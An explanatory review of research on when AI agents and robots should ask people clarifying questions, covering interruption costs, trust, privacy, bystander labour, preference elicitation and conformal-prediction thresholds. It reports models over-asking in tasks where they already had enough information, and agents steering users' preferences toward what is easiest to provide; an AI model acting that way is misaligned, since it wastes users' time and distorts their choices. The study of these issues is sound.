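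The assistant used simple rules to decide when to speak up. Participants took up 73 per cent of its contributions after they had changed several lines at once, and 67 per cent after they had run the program. When it spoke up after they had finished a block of code, often just to ask whether they needed anything else, they ignored it about half the time.

Participants said they were usually thinking hard when they stopped typing, so a pause was a bad time to interrupt. The designers had expected them to have attention to spare. Debugging was a good time to interrupt. It made up 26 per cent of exchanges with the assistant but only 7 per cent of the disruptions, probably because people who have just seen their program fail want to hear why.

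Professional developers also preferred to hear from an assistant at the end of a piece of work. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 developers for five days as they did their normal work in a JetBrains code editor. When the assistant offered to review changes a developer had just committed (saved to the project's history as a finished step), developers engaged with 52 per cent of the offers. When it offered more help after a developer had rejected one of its edits, they engaged with 31 per cent and dismissed 62 per cent. One developer said this second kind of offer felt "like advertisement".

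The interventions closest to a clarifying question were those made when a developer's instruction was ambiguous. Developers engaged with 46 per cent of these and dismissed 23 per cent, but there were only 35. The assistant also said something different at each kind of moment, so the study can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of what the assistant said. Developers may welcome an offer to review finished code more than a second attempt at a rejected edit, whatever the timing.

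A review can also wait until the developer has finished, whereas an agent that lacks information may be unable to continue. Waiting for a natural break to ask avoids interrupting the person mid-task but may leave the agent idle if it has no other work.

The wording matters as well as the moment. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, propose a measure in which every question costs one unit, plus up to one more for being hard to read and up to one more for being avoidable:

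cost of a question = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

A question is avoidable if the answer is already in the conversation, the agent's tools could find it, the task doesn't need it, or the user can't supply it. A language model scores both parts of the measure. Zhang and colleagues then showed people pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions and asked which demanded more effort from the user. Excluding ties, people agreed with the measure 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. So counting questions misses differences in effort that people notice. However, these raters were reading other people's conversations, not being interrupted in their own work.

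People also differ in how they react to a machine that speaks unprompted. *Jarvis* (2026) tested a speech agent that joins group conversations, and 18 of 23 participants rated its contributions 4 or 5 for helpfulness. Willingness to use it averaged 4.0 among those who used a voice assistant at least once a month and 2.8 among those who never did. A setting that suits one person may therefore not suit another, and someone who dislikes AI may find even a well-timed question unwelcome.

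### Whether people agree to help

Research on favours between people is more encouraging than interruption research, which treats a question purely as a loss to the person asked. In *If You Need Help, Just Ask*, Flynn and Lake (2008) had people predict how likely others were to agree to requests for help, and then make the requests. The askers underestimated the likelihood of agreement by as much as half. In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, Zhao and Epley (2022) found that people who needed help also underestimated how good helpers would feel afterwards and overestimated how inconvenienced they would feel.

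If these results carry over to machines, a designer who imagines how annoying a robot's request will be is likely to make the robot ask too rarely. But Flynn and Lake's explanation for their result gives a reason to doubt that they carry over. They found that askers think about how much trouble it is to help, while the people they ask also feel awkward about refusing. Someone who refuses a stranger has to do it face to face, but refusing a delivery robot may hardly be awkward at all.

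The office workers whom Iqbal and Horvitz interviewed described this pressure. Some answered instant messages faster than emails because they felt that somebody was waiting. When an agent sends the message, there may be nobody waiting. One developer who ran several coding agents did worry about "wasting my agent's time", but the concern was lost productivity, not rudeness.

The good feeling people get from helping each other may not carry over to helping a robot either. Helping someone is pleasant partly because they need the help and are grateful for it. A robot can say thank you, but the helper may suspect that the thanks mean nothing, or that a company is the one really benefiting. It would be different if the robot were carrying a neighbour's shopping and told the helper so.

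Experiments suggest that people carry at least some social habits over to robots. In *Help Me Please*, Srinivasan and Takayama (2016) tested politeness strategies on people who watched videos of a robot asking for help. The viewers' willingness to help largely followed politeness theory, which predicts that people's responses to each other's requests depend on the wording, the size of the favour and the relationship between the two parties. In a second experiment with a real robot, people helped nearly 50 per cent faster if they believed it was acting on its own than if they believed a person was operating it. Perhaps they thought an operator could solve the problem. If so, people help a machine more readily when nobody else seems to be responsible for it, which is roughly the opposite of what the vending-machine comparison predicts.

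In *To Help or Not to Help a Service Robot*, Hüttenrauch and Eklundh (2006) studied bystanders whom a robot asked for help with fetching coffee. They found that people's willingness to help depended on how busy they were.

How often people agree to help is a poor measure of how much a request burdens them. If people say yes because refusing is uncomfortable, a robot that gets help nine times out of ten may be imposing on most of its helpers. An agent that learns only from its success rate would then ask more and more often. To measure the burden, it would need to make refusing easy and count how many people still help.

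### What asking does to trust

Designers may worry that a machine looks incompetent when it asks for help. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied this with a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves while a student supervised it. The robot could try alone or ask the student to steer its arm, and the student could also take over unasked. Working alone, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time on clear shelves and 75 per cent when obstacles were in the way.

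Mangalindan and colleagues used data from 33 students to fit a model in which trust is either high or low and is inferred from how often the student takes over. When trust was low, a success on a hard shelf restored it with an estimated probability of 0.64. Asking for help on a hard shelf restored it with a probability of 0.13, but the standard error was 0.17, so the true effect may be zero. Asking on an easy shelf left trust unchanged, again with a wide margin of error, whereas failing on one turned high trust into low with a probability of 0.71.

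They then used the model to control the robot. The new version asked for help on hard shelves unless it was at least fairly confident that the student trusted it. With 18 new participants, its median score was 84, compared with 69 for a version that never asked. Participants also gave it a higher average trust rating, 50.7 compared with 44.9. The questionnaire asked mostly how often the robot would be dependable, malfunction or make errors, so the ratings measured perceived competence as much as trust.

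However, the scoring favoured asking. The team got one point when the student helped on request and none when the student stepped in uninvited, although the student did the same work. The version that never asked was also a weak comparison, because the researchers estimated that trying a hard shelf alone was barely better than asking (1.02 points against 1). Without a third version that asked on every hard shelf, the experiment can't show that keeping track of trust made the difference. It does show that people can think better of a robot that asks for help than of one that doesn't.

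With software assistants, questions may make people too comfortable. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The researchers assembled the assistant's answers from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance, and two of the three answers each person received broke a requirement stated in the instructions. For example, a user who needed the lock within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves, and the assistant would recommend an otherwise suitable lock that took two weeks to arrive.

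People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They didn't mind being asked, and few said it took extra effort. But they spent less time reading each of the AI's answers (55 seconds, compared with 81 without questions) and accepted more of them unchanged (60 per cent, compared with 46). They accepted more of the correct answers (76 per cent, up from 61) and more of the faulty ones (52 per cent, up from 39).

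Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the assistant's answers followed the preferences people had stated, whereas the other group got options picked at random. Requests for changes on grounds of taste fell from 19 to 11 per cent of answers. But people became less watchful where the assistant had asked something. They accepted 60 per cent of faulty answers when the fault was in a part of the decision that a question had touched on, and 43 per cent when it was elsewhere. They pointed out the fault in 23 per cent of the first kind and 37 per cent of the second.

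General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the change. Zheng and colleagues think a completed exchange makes people feel the matter is settled, but they can't separate this from the effect of people seeing their own preference in the answer. Nobody in the experiment had to use the lock they chose, so real buyers might check more carefully.

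Asking a question may make the person less likely to catch the agent's other mistakes, and decision models leave out this cost. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should take extra care over the parts it has asked about. This seems right, since the user is least likely to check those parts.

### What a question reveals about the user

When an agent asks someone other than the user a question, it also gives that person information. If an agent rearranging its user's week asks a colleague, "Can Thursday's meeting move, because of the hospital appointment?", the colleague learns about the appointment. A robot that asks a neighbour which of two boxes holds the antidepressants reveals that one of them does, even if the neighbour doesn't know which.

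An agent can protect its user's privacy by leaving out the reason for its question, and "Can Thursday's meeting move?" would often be enough. But it will sometimes get a worse answer or have to ask twice, because reasons make a question easier to answer. Zhang and colleagues' measure is partly based on whether a reader can tell what the agent needs and why. The colleague might say no to moving a meeting for convenience but yes to moving it for a hospital visit.

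Replies can also reveal private information. A helpful neighbour who tells a delivery robot that the person upstairs is never home before seven has disclosed that person's routine to a machine that may store it. Bystanders seldom know what a robot records or who can see it later, so they can't judge what they are agreeing to when they answer.

Giving an agent a task does not obviously give it permission to explain the task to other people. Human assistants also have to decide how much to say, and arguably they manage this with tact. But a colleague can ask a secretary who phones to keep something quiet, whereas an agent's question in a shared channel stays there for anyone to search. If the task involves health, money or employment, it would be safer for the agent to ask the user first, even though this means two interruptions instead of one.

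### Asking bystanders to work for a company

The user can agree to the loss of privacy, but can't agree on a stranger's behalf to give up the stranger's time. A passer-by who presses a lift button because a company's delivery robot asked does a few seconds of unpaid work for the company.

One argument for letting a robot ask passers-by for help is that people often help each other in similar ways. Someone who holds a door for a courier also saves the courier's employer money, and few people would call that exploitation. The passer-by is free to refuse. The parcel may also be for a neighbour, and getting the robot moving again clears the pavement for everyone.

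One objection to robots asking passers-by for help is that a robot, unlike a human courier, doesn't return the favour to anyone. A courier benefits personally when someone opens a door and may hold one for somebody else tomorrow. The company also chose to send a machine that can't press buttons, and so passed part of the work of delivery to people who never agreed to do it. More of that work would fall to those who spend the most time in lobbies and on pavements, such as cleaners and security guards. And if people find it hard to say no, their freedom to refuse protects them less than it seems to.

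Small requests add up when many robots make them. If a robot asks 20 people a day for half a minute each, it gets ten minutes of help. A thousand such robots would use 167 hours of strangers' time every day, about as much as 21 full-time workers provide. A company that plans its robots' routes around that help is relying on free labour, even though each request is trivial.

An occasional request that people can ignore without consequence seems fair, but it doesn't seem fair for a business to depend on such requests to survive. Companies could instead pay people for their help. Waymo's pilot programme in Atlanta, which pays delivery drivers to close the doors of its cars, shows that a company can find and pay willing helpers at short notice. Paying for a two-second answer to a question would be harder, since arranging the payment might take the passer-by longer than answering.

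### Months of questions from many machines

Laboratory experiments are too short to show how people respond to repeated questions over time. Participants in Mark and colleagues' study reported more stress after about 20 minutes of interrupted work, and the researchers say they can't tell whether people would get used to the interruptions or feel steadily worse. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study made only three decisions. Even Kuo and colleagues' field study covered only five days of use. Developers' responses to the assistant stayed fairly steady over that time, but the number of active users fell from 18 to 8, and those who stayed may have been the ones who liked it.

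Over several months, people might learn which questions matter and answer them faster, or they might start approving everything without reading it. Someone who enjoys helping a robot the first time may avoid it by the thirtieth.

Experiments also usually involve one machine, while many software developers now run several. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced users of coding agents at Microsoft, most of whom worked with two to four sessions at a time. All 14 found it a burden to coordinate and track the agents. They used to rest or read while the computer was busy, but one who ran five or six agents was now "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

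They also missed many of the questions. Developers most consistently missed requests for clarification and reports of errors, which needed the quickest response. Some returned to a session to find that it had been waiting for an answer. So an agent can ask the right question at a reasonable moment and still get no reply because its user is busy with another agent.

Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows which agent is waiting and what its question is. The tool also helps developers plan and record their work. In an experiment, 16 developers completed short tasks at a 63 per cent higher rate with it and reported that keeping track took less effort, but they did not feel significantly more in control. They also supervised one more agent at peak on average, so some of the attention they saved went to that agent and its questions.

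If five agents each ask one question every half hour, their user gets a question every six minutes on average. That is less time than the office workers in Iqbal and Horvitz's study took to return to their work after a single alert. Each agent may have correctly weighed its own question against the time it would take to answer, but without accounting for the questions from the other four.

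## Preference-learning experiments: which question to ask

If every question interrupts somebody, an agent should learn as much as it can from each one. Researchers study how to do this in work on preference elicitation, which means finding out what a person wants by asking questions or offering choices. In most of their experiments, participants are already there to answer, so the results show which questions an agent learns most from, but not whether it should interrupt someone to ask them.

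Many of these experiments use active learning, in which the learner chooses the questions it expects to learn the most from instead of taking whatever examples people give it.

### Why easy questions can teach more

The usual measure of what an answer teaches is information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − expected H(answer | preference)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A reply that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit, and a reply the robot can predict with certainty has an entropy of 0. The first term is how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew what the person wanted, because people hesitate and misjudge. The difference is how much the reply is expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty about the person's preference.

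Suppose a robot carries plates, and its user is equally likely to want it to move fast or slowly. The robot demonstrates two speeds and asks which is better. Both replies are equally likely, so the robot's uncertainty about the reply is 1 bit. The information it gains is that 1 bit minus the uncertainty caused by the user's mistakes. If the speeds are so close that the user picks the wrong one 30 per cent of the time, mistakes account for 0.88 bits and the robot gains only 0.12. If the speeds are far apart and the user errs 5 per cent of the time, mistakes account for 0.29 bits and the robot gains 0.71. Six of the hard comparisons teach the robot less than one easy one.

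A question can also be too easy. Anyone can say whether they want their plates dropped, but the robot already knows the answer, so both terms are close to zero.

### Choosing between robot movements

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied active learning to driving. People find it hard to demonstrate or score an aggressive manoeuvre, but they can watch two manoeuvres and say which they prefer. The program represented a person's preferences as a set of weights on features of the movement. It generated its own pairs of manoeuvres and showed the person the pair whose answer was expected to rule out the largest volume of possible weights. In simulation, it found the right weights faster than programs that did not choose their questions actively or generate their own pairs.

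Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this rule. With two options, the expected volume removed is

1 − (P(A)² + P(B)²)

where P(A) and P(B) are the chances the robot gives to each reply. The expression is highest when the replies are equally likely, whatever the reason. In the plate example, the easy comparison and the hard one both score 0.5, and so does a choice between two identical movements, which would teach the robot nothing. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that considers speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second and asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. They argue that the rule had worked in practice only because the search for the best pair usually got stuck on a more useful one.

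Information gain avoids this, but the robot needs an estimate of how often people err. Bıyık and colleagues used a standard model in which people usually choose the option they value more, and choose it more reliably the larger the difference:

chance of choosing A = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Here R is how much the person values each movement. A difference of 0.85 gives the 30 per cent error rate in the plate example, and a difference of 2.94 gives 5 per cent.

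Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on four simulated tasks with 100 simulated people each. Information gain led to faster learning on all four, and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. Allowing them to reply "about equal" reduced the errors further. In tests with real people, 15 answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated ball-tossing robot, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person saw 30 pairs per task, half from each rule, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions easier on every task. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the movement the robot learned from those questions.

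The groups were small, and the researchers had asked participants to rank the features in plain words beforehand so that their choices would be consistent. A household that has never thought about how fast its robot should carry plates would probably choose less consistently.

Bıyık and colleagues' robot decides when to stop asking by the same rule as Dong and colleagues' agent, with information gain as the value of a question. It stops once no question would provide enough information to justify the person's time. Waiting for a better question later doesn't help, because on average a question provides no more information after other answers than it would now. Since information gain is measured in bits, a designer still has to decide how much of a person's time each bit is worth.

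How much the robot needs to know also depends on the task. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, simulated a self-driving car that predicts another driver's actions from a learned model of what that driver wants. After 100 comparisons, Sadigh took 0.1 (in the model's own units) as a plausible limit on the model's error. An error of that size was small enough for changing lanes, where problems began at 0.11, but too large for an intersection, where an error of 0.025 was enough to break the safety requirement.

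### Which kinds of question people like

A robot can ask for more than a choice between two movements. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compared three kinds of question. In a label question, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right. In a demonstration question, it takes up a starting position and asks the person to show it what to do from there. In a feature question, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the height matters.

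To see how people ask questions, the researchers first had twelve participants learn four simple tasks from videos and let them question the experimenter freely. Each participant asked about 41 questions. Of these, 82 per cent were about features and only 4 per cent were requests for a demonstration. Four in five were yes-or-no questions. Participants also handled or pointed at the objects as they spoke, for example holding up a green circle to ask whether the top layer had to be green.

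In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. Simon asked them two scripted questions about each skill.

| | Label: "Can I pour cereal like this?" | Demonstration: "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | Feature: "Can I pour at different heights?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to ask | 14.1 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Seconds to answer | 3.3 | 24.1 | 7.2 |
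| People who found it smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| People who found it easiest | 10 | 3 | 5 |

Label questions took the least time to answer, but the person first had to watch the robot pour the cereal. Including that time, label and feature questions each took about 17 seconds, and demonstration questions took 31. The differences in ease were small enough to be due to chance. Each kind of question was also paired with only one skill, so people's reactions may partly reflect the skill rather than the question. And because the robot wasn't learning from the answers, the experiment can't show which kind of question would have taught it most.

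Quick answers sometimes left out details. One participant said yes to a way of pouring cereal, then wrote in the questionnaire that it would work only with a full box. An agent that asks yes-or-no questions therefore needs to understand answers like "it depends", and perhaps to invite them.

People may also decline to answer. Cakmak and Thomaz report that in their earlier research, teachers sometimes ignored a robot's question if they thought it was a bad one, and didn't enjoy a constant stream of questions. In that research, *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) tried robots that asked at every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher invited a question.

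### Interviews by a language model

A language model can ask about anything, whereas a robot that learns weights can ask only about the features its designers listed. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes and then predict their judgements on new cases. The experiment had 388 participants and covered three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some people open questions and others yes-or-no questions, and gave a third group invented examples to judge. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph about what they wanted.

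The interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, though on the loaf of bread the difference could have been due to chance. People generally found the interviews less demanding than writing a paragraph, particularly when they only had to answer yes or no, or judge an example.

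In the email task, the paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information about the person, and only the invented examples made them significantly better. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. People seem to be better at judging a particular address than at stating the rule they use, so an agent that needs such a rule should probably ask them to judge examples.

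Interviewing by language model is somewhat less precise. Bıyık and colleagues' robot calculated the gain from every candidate question, whereas GPT-4 was only told to ask something informative and easy to answer. It is hard to say whether GPT-4 picked the best question, because no one knows which question about a stranger's reading tastes would have been best.

### Can language models find the question that matters?

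*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using problems with a known right question. Each problem lacks at most one fact. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to say how many are left. The right question is how many she had at the start. Asking how many she ate is useless because the problem already gives that number. The model picks from a list of questions, and in some of the planning problems the correct choice is that no question is needed.

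The best models of early 2025 chose correctly in over 90 per cent of the school mathematics problems, but none reached 50 per cent on the logic or planning problems. Those problems were solvable, since a simple search program that worked through them to a depth of ten steps scored 99.8 per cent on logic and 93.9 per cent on planning.

Weak reasoning does not fully explain the failures. Li, Kim and Wang repeated the analysis using only problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. Scores on the logic problems hardly changed, and the best score on the planning problems rose only to 54 per cent. Models often failed to identify the missing fact even when they could have used it to solve the problem.

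Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones tend to make a different kind of mistake. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a missing preference matters. Suppose a group is choosing a flat and hasn't said whether it cares more about price or commuting time. If the same flat is best either way, the agent should choose it without asking. If the best flat depends on the answer, it should ask. If no flat meets the group's requirements, learning more about preferences won't help, so the agent should propose relaxing one.

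GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6 per cent of 4,320 such tasks. It erred in 14 per cent of the half where it should simply have acted, and in under 1 per cent of the half where it needed to ask or propose a change. Claude Sonnet 5 also made most of its errors (468 of 551) in tasks where it already had enough information to act. These models could recognise that information was missing but sometimes failed to recognise that they could act without it.

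Some of this over-asking came from how the researchers worded the task. On another set of matched pairs, in which one task called for action and the other for a question or a change, GPT-6 Astra judged both correctly 76.7 per cent of the time. This rose to 98.3 per cent when the instructions spelled out exactly what a reply had to contain. The tasks also define all the possible preferences precisely, whereas an agent in a real household has to think of them itself.

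Without a defined list, models differ in what they rate as worth finding out. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) compared how several models scored the same pieces of information across 71 topics. The models scored information closely matching a topic as worth having, but otherwise most correlations between pairs of models were only 0.2 to 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Changing only an agent's model may therefore change the questions it asks.

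In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), researchers trained language models to imitate a program that calculates which question has the highest expected information gain and always asks that one. The models' skill at choosing questions did not carry over to kinds of task left out of the training.

Asking more questions doesn't always help, even if the user never gets tired or annoyed. When Deng and colleagues let an agent ask a simulated user more questions, the agent's success rate rose from about 15 to over 21 per cent, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that the extra conversation distracted the agent from its task.

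### Remembering the answer

Stored answers, like the standing preferences that the robot harness Thea keeps, should save the most questions when a preference comes up often and rarely changes. But *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* cites evidence that language models accumulate stale or conflicting records over many interactions unless something controls what they store and when they discard it.

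Information gain shows how a stored answer becomes less useful over time. In an invented example, a household tells its robot that it wants to keep sour milk, and each month there is a 5 per cent chance that the household switches to the opposite preference. After one month the robot can be 95 per cent sure of the stored answer, so asking again would yield about 0.29 bits even if the household always replied correctly. Asking again would yield 0.57 bits after three months and 0.79 after six, almost as much as if the robot had never asked.

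A memory can still make the later question easier to answer. "Are you still keeping sour milk for pancakes?" takes less effort than an open question about what to do with the carton. Cakmak and Thomaz noticed that people asked similar questions when they were fairly sure of the answer, such as "I turn it clockwise, right?" But this wording may lead people to say yes too quickly.

None of these experiments followed the same people long enough to measure how many questions an agent avoids by remembering earlier answers, or how often remembering leads it to guess without telling the person. An agent that relies on a stored answer is inferring that the answer still holds. That is usually fine when the action can be undone, but a robot with a six-month-old record should ask before pouring the milk away.

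### What people can tell a machine about themselves

The calculation of information gain assumes that a preference exists before the question and that the answer reports it with some random error. But errors are not always random. A person who misremembers what they usually do may give the same wrong answer every time, and repeating the question will only make the robot more confident in it. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of how people choose.

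People may also make up their minds while answering. Someone who has never thought about how fast a robot should carry plates has to decide on the spot, and might decide differently if offered a different pair of speeds. Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for such an effect and found that people interviewed by GPT-4 and people who had only written a paragraph answered "yes" to similar proportions of the test questions. This is some evidence against an effect, but a comparison between groups would miss interviews that pushed some people towards yes and as many others towards no. Participants said the interviews raised considerations they had not thought of, which probably changed some people's minds.

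It may not always matter if a question changes what someone wants. If an interview makes someone realise that they care about an article's politics, they may be glad to have the new preference. It matters more when the agent's options steer people towards whatever is easiest for the agent to provide, because their later answers will then appear to confirm that they wanted it all along.

Tired people answer less carefully. If a user's error rate on an easy comparison rises from 5 to 15 per cent over an afternoon, the information gained from each answer falls from 0.71 bits to 0.39. A robot that still assumes a 5 per cent error rate will then give the answers too much weight. Bıyık and colleagues' method lets a designer penalise a question more heavily when the person has already seen similar ones, which makes the robot stop sooner but does not correct the weight it gives later answers. Their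 participants answered 30 questions per task, far more than most people would tolerate from a household robot, so a practical system should ask its most informative questions early.

### When watching does as well

People reveal what they want without answering questions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) sets out a single way to interpret many kinds of behaviour as evidence of a person's preferences, including demonstrating a task, pushing a robot away and switching it off. Learning this way takes little of people's time, because they are mostly doing what they would have done anyway.

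Inferring a preference from someone's choices works best when they have made the same choice many times, with real alternatives available. If someone in the household makes pancakes with sour milk every Sunday, a robot that has watched for two months hardly needs to ask. A single observation is much weaker evidence. The person may have used the sour milk because there was no fresh milk, and the robot could wrongly conclude that they like it.

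A robot that only watches people also misses options they would accept but don't happen to use. In Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment, the robot Simon asked about a good way of pouring cereal that no participant had demonstrated, probably because Simon's arm was hard to move into that position. Participants took about three seconds to answer that they approved of it, which Simon could not have learned by watching them.

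A few minutes of conversation can also predict someone's preferences better than a few minutes of observed choices. In an experiment by Li, Tamkin and colleagues, some participants rated real articles while others answered open questions from GPT-4. The answers predicted participants' tastes better than the ratings did. This result applies mainly to new users, since a news site with years of someone's reading history would have far more data.

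People may also want a machine to behave differently from them. Sadigh cautions that what people say they prefer in a comparison may differ from what they would do in practice. A driver who habitually speeds might want a self-driving car to keep to the limit. Another car should rely on watching that driver to predict what they will do at a junction, but the driver's own car should ask how fast to drive them home.

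## Laboratory robots: setting the level of doubt at which to ask

A confidence threshold works only if the robot's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right, but the language models that plan for many robots often give high probabilities to wrong actions. Some roboticists therefore test the model on tasks with known answers before choosing the threshold. Others let a robot learn from experience when it helps to ask.

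### How conformal prediction sets the cut-off

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that follows the first approach. In the paper's opening example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

KnowNo has the language model propose four possible next actions. It adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list and labels the options A to E. It then asks the model for the letter of the correct option and reads the probability of each letter. Comparing letters is fairer than comparing whole sentences, because a sentence's probability depends on its length. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the robot asked for help in every task with a vague quantity, such as "a few blocks", compared with 79 per cent of those tasks when they scored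 letters.

These probabilities may still be badly wrong, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses a cut-off by looking at how the model did on earlier tasks:

1. Collect tasks like those the robot will face, and mark the right option in each. Ren and colleagues used 400 of these calibration tasks.
2. Score each task as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely.
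3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where N is the number of tasks and ε is the acceptable failure rate. With 400 tasks and a 15 per cent failure rate, this is the 341st score.
4. Subtract that score from 1 to get the cut-off.
5. In a new task, keep every option whose probability is at least the cut-off. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask.

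Suppose the 341st score is 0.8, which makes the cut-off 0.2. The right option had a probability of 0.2 or more in at least 341 of the 400 calibration tasks, so it should reach 0.2 in about 85 per cent of similar tasks. If a robot gives its options probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, only the first two reach the cut-off, so it asks the person which one they meant. If the top option has 0.85, the others share 0.15 and all fall below 0.2, so the robot acts without asking.

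Whether the robot asks depends on the probability of its second-best option as well as its best. It acts when the probabilities are 0.60, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, but asks when they are 0.75, 0.22 and 0.03. A threshold on the best option alone could not produce both decisions, because any threshold that let the robot act at 0.60 would also let it act at 0.75.

Conformal prediction leaves an overconfident model's confidence unchanged and lowers the cut-off until enough right options pass. More wrong options then pass too, so a poor model asks more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced their usual model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E whatever the options were. The robot's plans were right 87 per cent of the time with either model, but the robot asked for help in 86 per cent of tasks with GPT-3.5 and 67 per cent with PaLM-2L.

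Ren and colleagues make the cut-off stricter in two ways. A sample of 400 tasks may be unusually easy by chance, so they choose a cut-off that gives them 99 per cent certainty of reaching the target. For a target of 85 per cent, that means aiming for about 89 per cent. Tasks with several steps also need more caution, because a robot that gets each of three steps right 85 per cent of the time completes only 61 per cent of its tasks. KnowNo therefore scores each calibration task by the step where the model gave the right option the lowest probability.

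### How often KnowNo asked, and how often it succeeded

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on three real robots. A two-armed robot had only ten trials, all with ambiguous instructions. It asked for help in nine and succeeded in nine. In the main tests, a single robot arm sorted toy food by a person's tastes, only some of which it knew. A wheeled robot in an office kitchen fetched things, put them in drawers or threw them away.

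| | Sorting food | Office kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Right plan | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed | 74% | 76% |
| Asked for help | 58% of steps | 67% of tasks |
| Task completed by a robot that never asked | 38% | 51% |

The plans met both targets. Ren and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that uses the model's probabilities without adjusting them, adding options from the most likely down until their total reaches a set level. When this rule was tuned to give equally good plans, the robot asked at 72 per cent of steps in the sorting task and in 81 per cent of kitchen tasks. Checking the model against known answers therefore reduced the number of questions by roughly a fifth.

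The robots still asked often, and in the sorting task the arm needed help at least once in 92 per cent of trials. The researchers had made many of the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a robot in a home might ask less. How often KnowNo asked also depended heavily on the kind of ambiguity. In simulated tasks with a target of 85 per cent, it asked 18 per cent of the time when the instruction used an odd name for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, and 69 per cent of the time when the position was vague, as in "next to the green bowl". This difference is roughly what one would want, because a model can infer what "receptacle" means but not which side of the bowl the person has in mind.

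### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo's guarantee covers the robot's choice of action, but not whether it carries out that action successfully. The kitchen robot's plans were right 87 per cent of the time, but it completed only 76 per cent of its tasks because its movements succeeded only about 86 per cent of the time. The guarantee also assumes that the robot has correctly identified the objects in front of it.

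The target success rate is also an average over all tasks. If two-thirds of a robot's instructions are clear and it gets 95 per cent of those right, it can meet a target of 85 per cent while getting only 65 per cent of the unclear ones right. Putting the metal bowl in the microwave counts as one mistake, the same as bringing the wrong bag of crisps. A decision model would require more certainty before the robot used the microwave, whereas KnowNo's user can only set a stricter target for everything or calibrate dangerous tasks separately.

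One kitchen task shows how a guess made without asking can look like a success. The instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", and there were two drawers. KnowNo kept only the option of putting the Coke in the top drawer, so it didn't ask. The person did mean the top drawer, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers over middle ones. In a home where drinks go in the middle drawer, the same bias would lead the robot to the wrong drawer.

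The method fails in the same way when new tasks differ from the calibration tasks. Suppose a robot calibrated in an office moves to the household that saves sour milk for pancakes. The model gives 0.90 to throwing the carton out and 0.05 to keeping it. Only throwing it out passes a cut-off of 0.2, so the robot does that without asking. In the office, such mistakes were rare enough to stay within the permitted 15 per cent. In this household, the robot makes one whenever milk goes sour, and the method has no check for whether the cut-off is out of date.

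If the new household instead gives clearer instructions than those used to choose the cut-off, the robot asks too often, because the cut-off keeps options that the robot could have ruled out.

Ren and colleagues drew their test tasks in the same way as their calibration tasks, so their experiments show that the guarantee holds when its conditions are met. They didn't test how quickly it weakens otherwise. They suggest that a robot could collect its calibration tasks in the user's own home. Labelling 400 tasks took about an hour and a half when each had a single step and about four hours when they had several. That is a lot of work for a household to do before the robot becomes helpful, and the household would have to redo some of it whenever its habits changed.

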